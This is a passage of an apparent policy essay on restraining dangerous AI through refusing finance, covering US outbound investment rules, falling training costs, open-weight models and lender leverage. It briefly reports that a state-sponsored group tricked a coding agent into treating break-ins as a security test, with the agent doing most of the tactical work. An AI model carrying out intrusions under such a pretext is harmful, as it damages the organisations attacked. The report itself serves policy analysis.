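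The main limit, 10²⁵ operations, is far below the frontier. If each of Nvidia's B200 chips does about 900 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 reaches the limit in about 31 hours, and a cluster of 10,000, which costs about $0.8 billion, reaches it in 13 days.

In October 2026, the Treasury proposed to drop the limits and ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system. The law behind the proposal did not require such a broad ban, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's explanation that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". The proposal is open for comments until December 7, and the law calls for final rules by March 13, 2027.

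| An American investor wants to | Rules in force | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a stake in a private Chinese developer with a model above 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
| Buy a stake in one whose models used 10²³ to 10²⁵ | Must notify | Banned |
| Buy a stake in one with smaller models and no listed use | Allowed | Banned |
| Buy a Chinese developer's shares on a stock exchange | Allowed | Allowed |
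| Make an ordinary bank loan to a Chinese developer | Allowed | Allowed |

Current US outbound investment rules cover debt only if the lender can convert it into shares or gets rights like a shareholder's, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). The proposal adds an explicit exception for bank lending, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An American bank could therefore lend to a Chinese developer in which its venture capital arm could not buy a share, although other rules, such as sanctions, might still prevent the loan. The proposal also keeps exceptions for funds registered with the SEC and for stakes of up to $2 million in private funds. Investors lose several of these exceptions if they get a board seat or a veto beyond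 a minority shareholder's normal protections.

Enforcement is at an early stage. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the first 21 months. In October 2026 it announced its first penalty, a $200,000 fine against the parent company of Plug and Play, a Silicon Valley start-up investor, for not reporting an investment of about $90,000 in a Chinese robotics company.

The rules do not cover a Gulf fund that invests its own money in China, or anyone who invests in an American developer. The restrictions depend on a developer's nationality, regardless of how careful it is, so an American can still finance a careless developer in Texas. But the rules show that a government can order its investors to refuse AI developers as a group, and that such an order can cover private funds as well as banks.

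Chinese developers have found money to replace foreign investment. Deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 and about 20 percent in 2023, according to Wang. Most of that fall came before the American rules, and Wang attributes it to growing tension between China and the United States, which the announcement of the rules in 2023 made worse. Yet Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 300 billion yuan (about $44 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *China’s computing card market projected to hit 1.44 trillion yuan by 2029* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

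### What if the same ability costs less every year?

Everything so far assumes that a dangerous model needs a frontier cluster. That may be true when a dangerous ability first appears, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on language tests had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months.

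Suppose a developer uses an $8 billion cluster to train the first model with a dangerous ability. The table shows what a cluster for training an equally capable model would cost in later years.

| Years later | Halving every 14 months | Threefold fall each year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| 1 | $4.4 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
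| 2 | $2.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 3 | $1.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.05 billion |
| 4 | $0.7 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.01 billion |

In the middle column, the price falls below $1 billion in just under two years. Hundreds of companies and many wealthy individuals could pay that without a lender. After four years, the price is about $100 million.

The table assumes that the newcomer has the data, the skilled staff and knowledge of the better methods, many of which leading developers keep secret. It also assumes that the efficiency gains apply to the dangerous ability as well as to language tests. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip than a large one. However, the table also assumes that computing gets no cheaper, and newer chips have already nearly halved the price of matching Colossus 1.

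Training a single model also costs much less than buying the cluster. A 90-day run on the $8 billion cluster uses a little over $300 million of computing, including electricity. Two years later, an equivalent run would use about $35 million. A group could rent that much computing without borrowing, though the cloud company could close the group's account.

Any rule based on the size of a training run becomes less effective as the computing needed to build a dangerous model falls. Belfield described a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that regulators would raise over time, so that it caught only a few companies. To keep catching models at a fixed level of danger, regulators would have to lower it instead. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations this year will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A loan covenant that applied only to training runs above a certain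 size would have the same weakness. Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms, or ways to train across many small sites, would make the case for regulating only the largest developers much weaker.

### Do the worst dangers stay at the frontier?

People can use a model they did not train. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, using Anthropic's coding agent to break into computer systems. The group tricked the agent into treating the work as a security test, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group attacked about 30 organizations and got into a few. It needed an account with Anthropic but no cluster of its own, so it did not need a loan that a chip lender could refuse.

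Anthropic could at least close such accounts. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained model for others to download and run. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte per parameter, three servers with eight B200 chips each could hold it. The computing hardware would cost about $1.1 million at Bernstein's prices.

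The British and American government testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models, which only their developers can run. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results, for which the institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
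| Complete attacks on that network, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Full control gained through 41 known browser flaws | 0 | About 20 |

Kimi K3 may be only months behind on the network attack. In March 2026, Britain's cyber security agency reported that the best public models could complete more than half, but not all, of a simulated attack on a company. If the two exercises were equally hard, Kimi K3 had overtaken those models by July. It was much further behind on the browser flaws.

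The main reply to the argument from falling costs is that the most dangerous abilities may keep appearing at the frontier, where only rich developers can reach them. Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which has reported that a preview version of its strongest model, working without human help, discovered critical security flaws in all the major browsers and operating systems. Defenders can use the newest models too, and if software companies repair those flaws first, a model that matches the preview two years later will find fewer of them. On this view, refusing to finance the largest clusters would still restrain the models that matter most.

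That reply works better for some dangers than for others. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that many organizations run old software and cannot afford AI defenses. Those organizations would remain exposed to attacks that use a two-year-old model. A model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus would also remain just as dangerous after better models appeared, unless vaccines or controls on laboratory supplies had improved in the meantime.

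For dangers of that second kind, a refusal would mainly delay them. By the table's middle estimate, keeping the first such model out of reach would give governments about two years before a billion-dollar company could build one, and about four years before a group with $100 million could.

### What can funders refuse after the cluster is built?

Once a developer has paid for its chips, lenders have little left to withhold. Suppose Marlow owns outright 100,000 chips and the building that houses them. A 90-day training run then costs it about $40 million in electricity, plus staff and maintenance.

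A developer with debts is more exposed to investors' refusal. Marlow, with an $8 billion loan on its $10 billion cluster, would pay about $160 million for electricity in the first year, $560 million in interest and, if it repaid the loan evenly over five years, $1.6 billion of principal. If its customers' payments did not cover that $2.3 billion, it would need more money, and investors could refuse to provide it. Once it had repaid the loan, it would pay only for electricity, maintenance and staff.

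A loan that comes due soon gives lenders a second chance to refuse. A bridge loan, like the one SpaceX took out in March 2026, is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term money. If Marlow had bought its chips with a one-year bridge loan, its lenders could refuse to renew it and force Marlow to find $8 billion or give up the chips. A careful developer would avoid that risk by borrowing for longer, even at a higher rate.

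Funders can also refuse to pay for expansion. Marlow then couldn't buy more chips, but it could do more with the ones it had as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, then after two years Marlow could train a model on its old cluster that would have needed nine times as many chips when the cluster opened. Rivals with new money would benefit from the same methods and have more chips, so Marlow would probably fall behind them, but it might still pass the level of ability that had worried its lenders. How fast it improved would depend partly on whether other developers published their methods, because finding new ones takes experiments, which would use some of the 100,000 chips Marlow needed for training.
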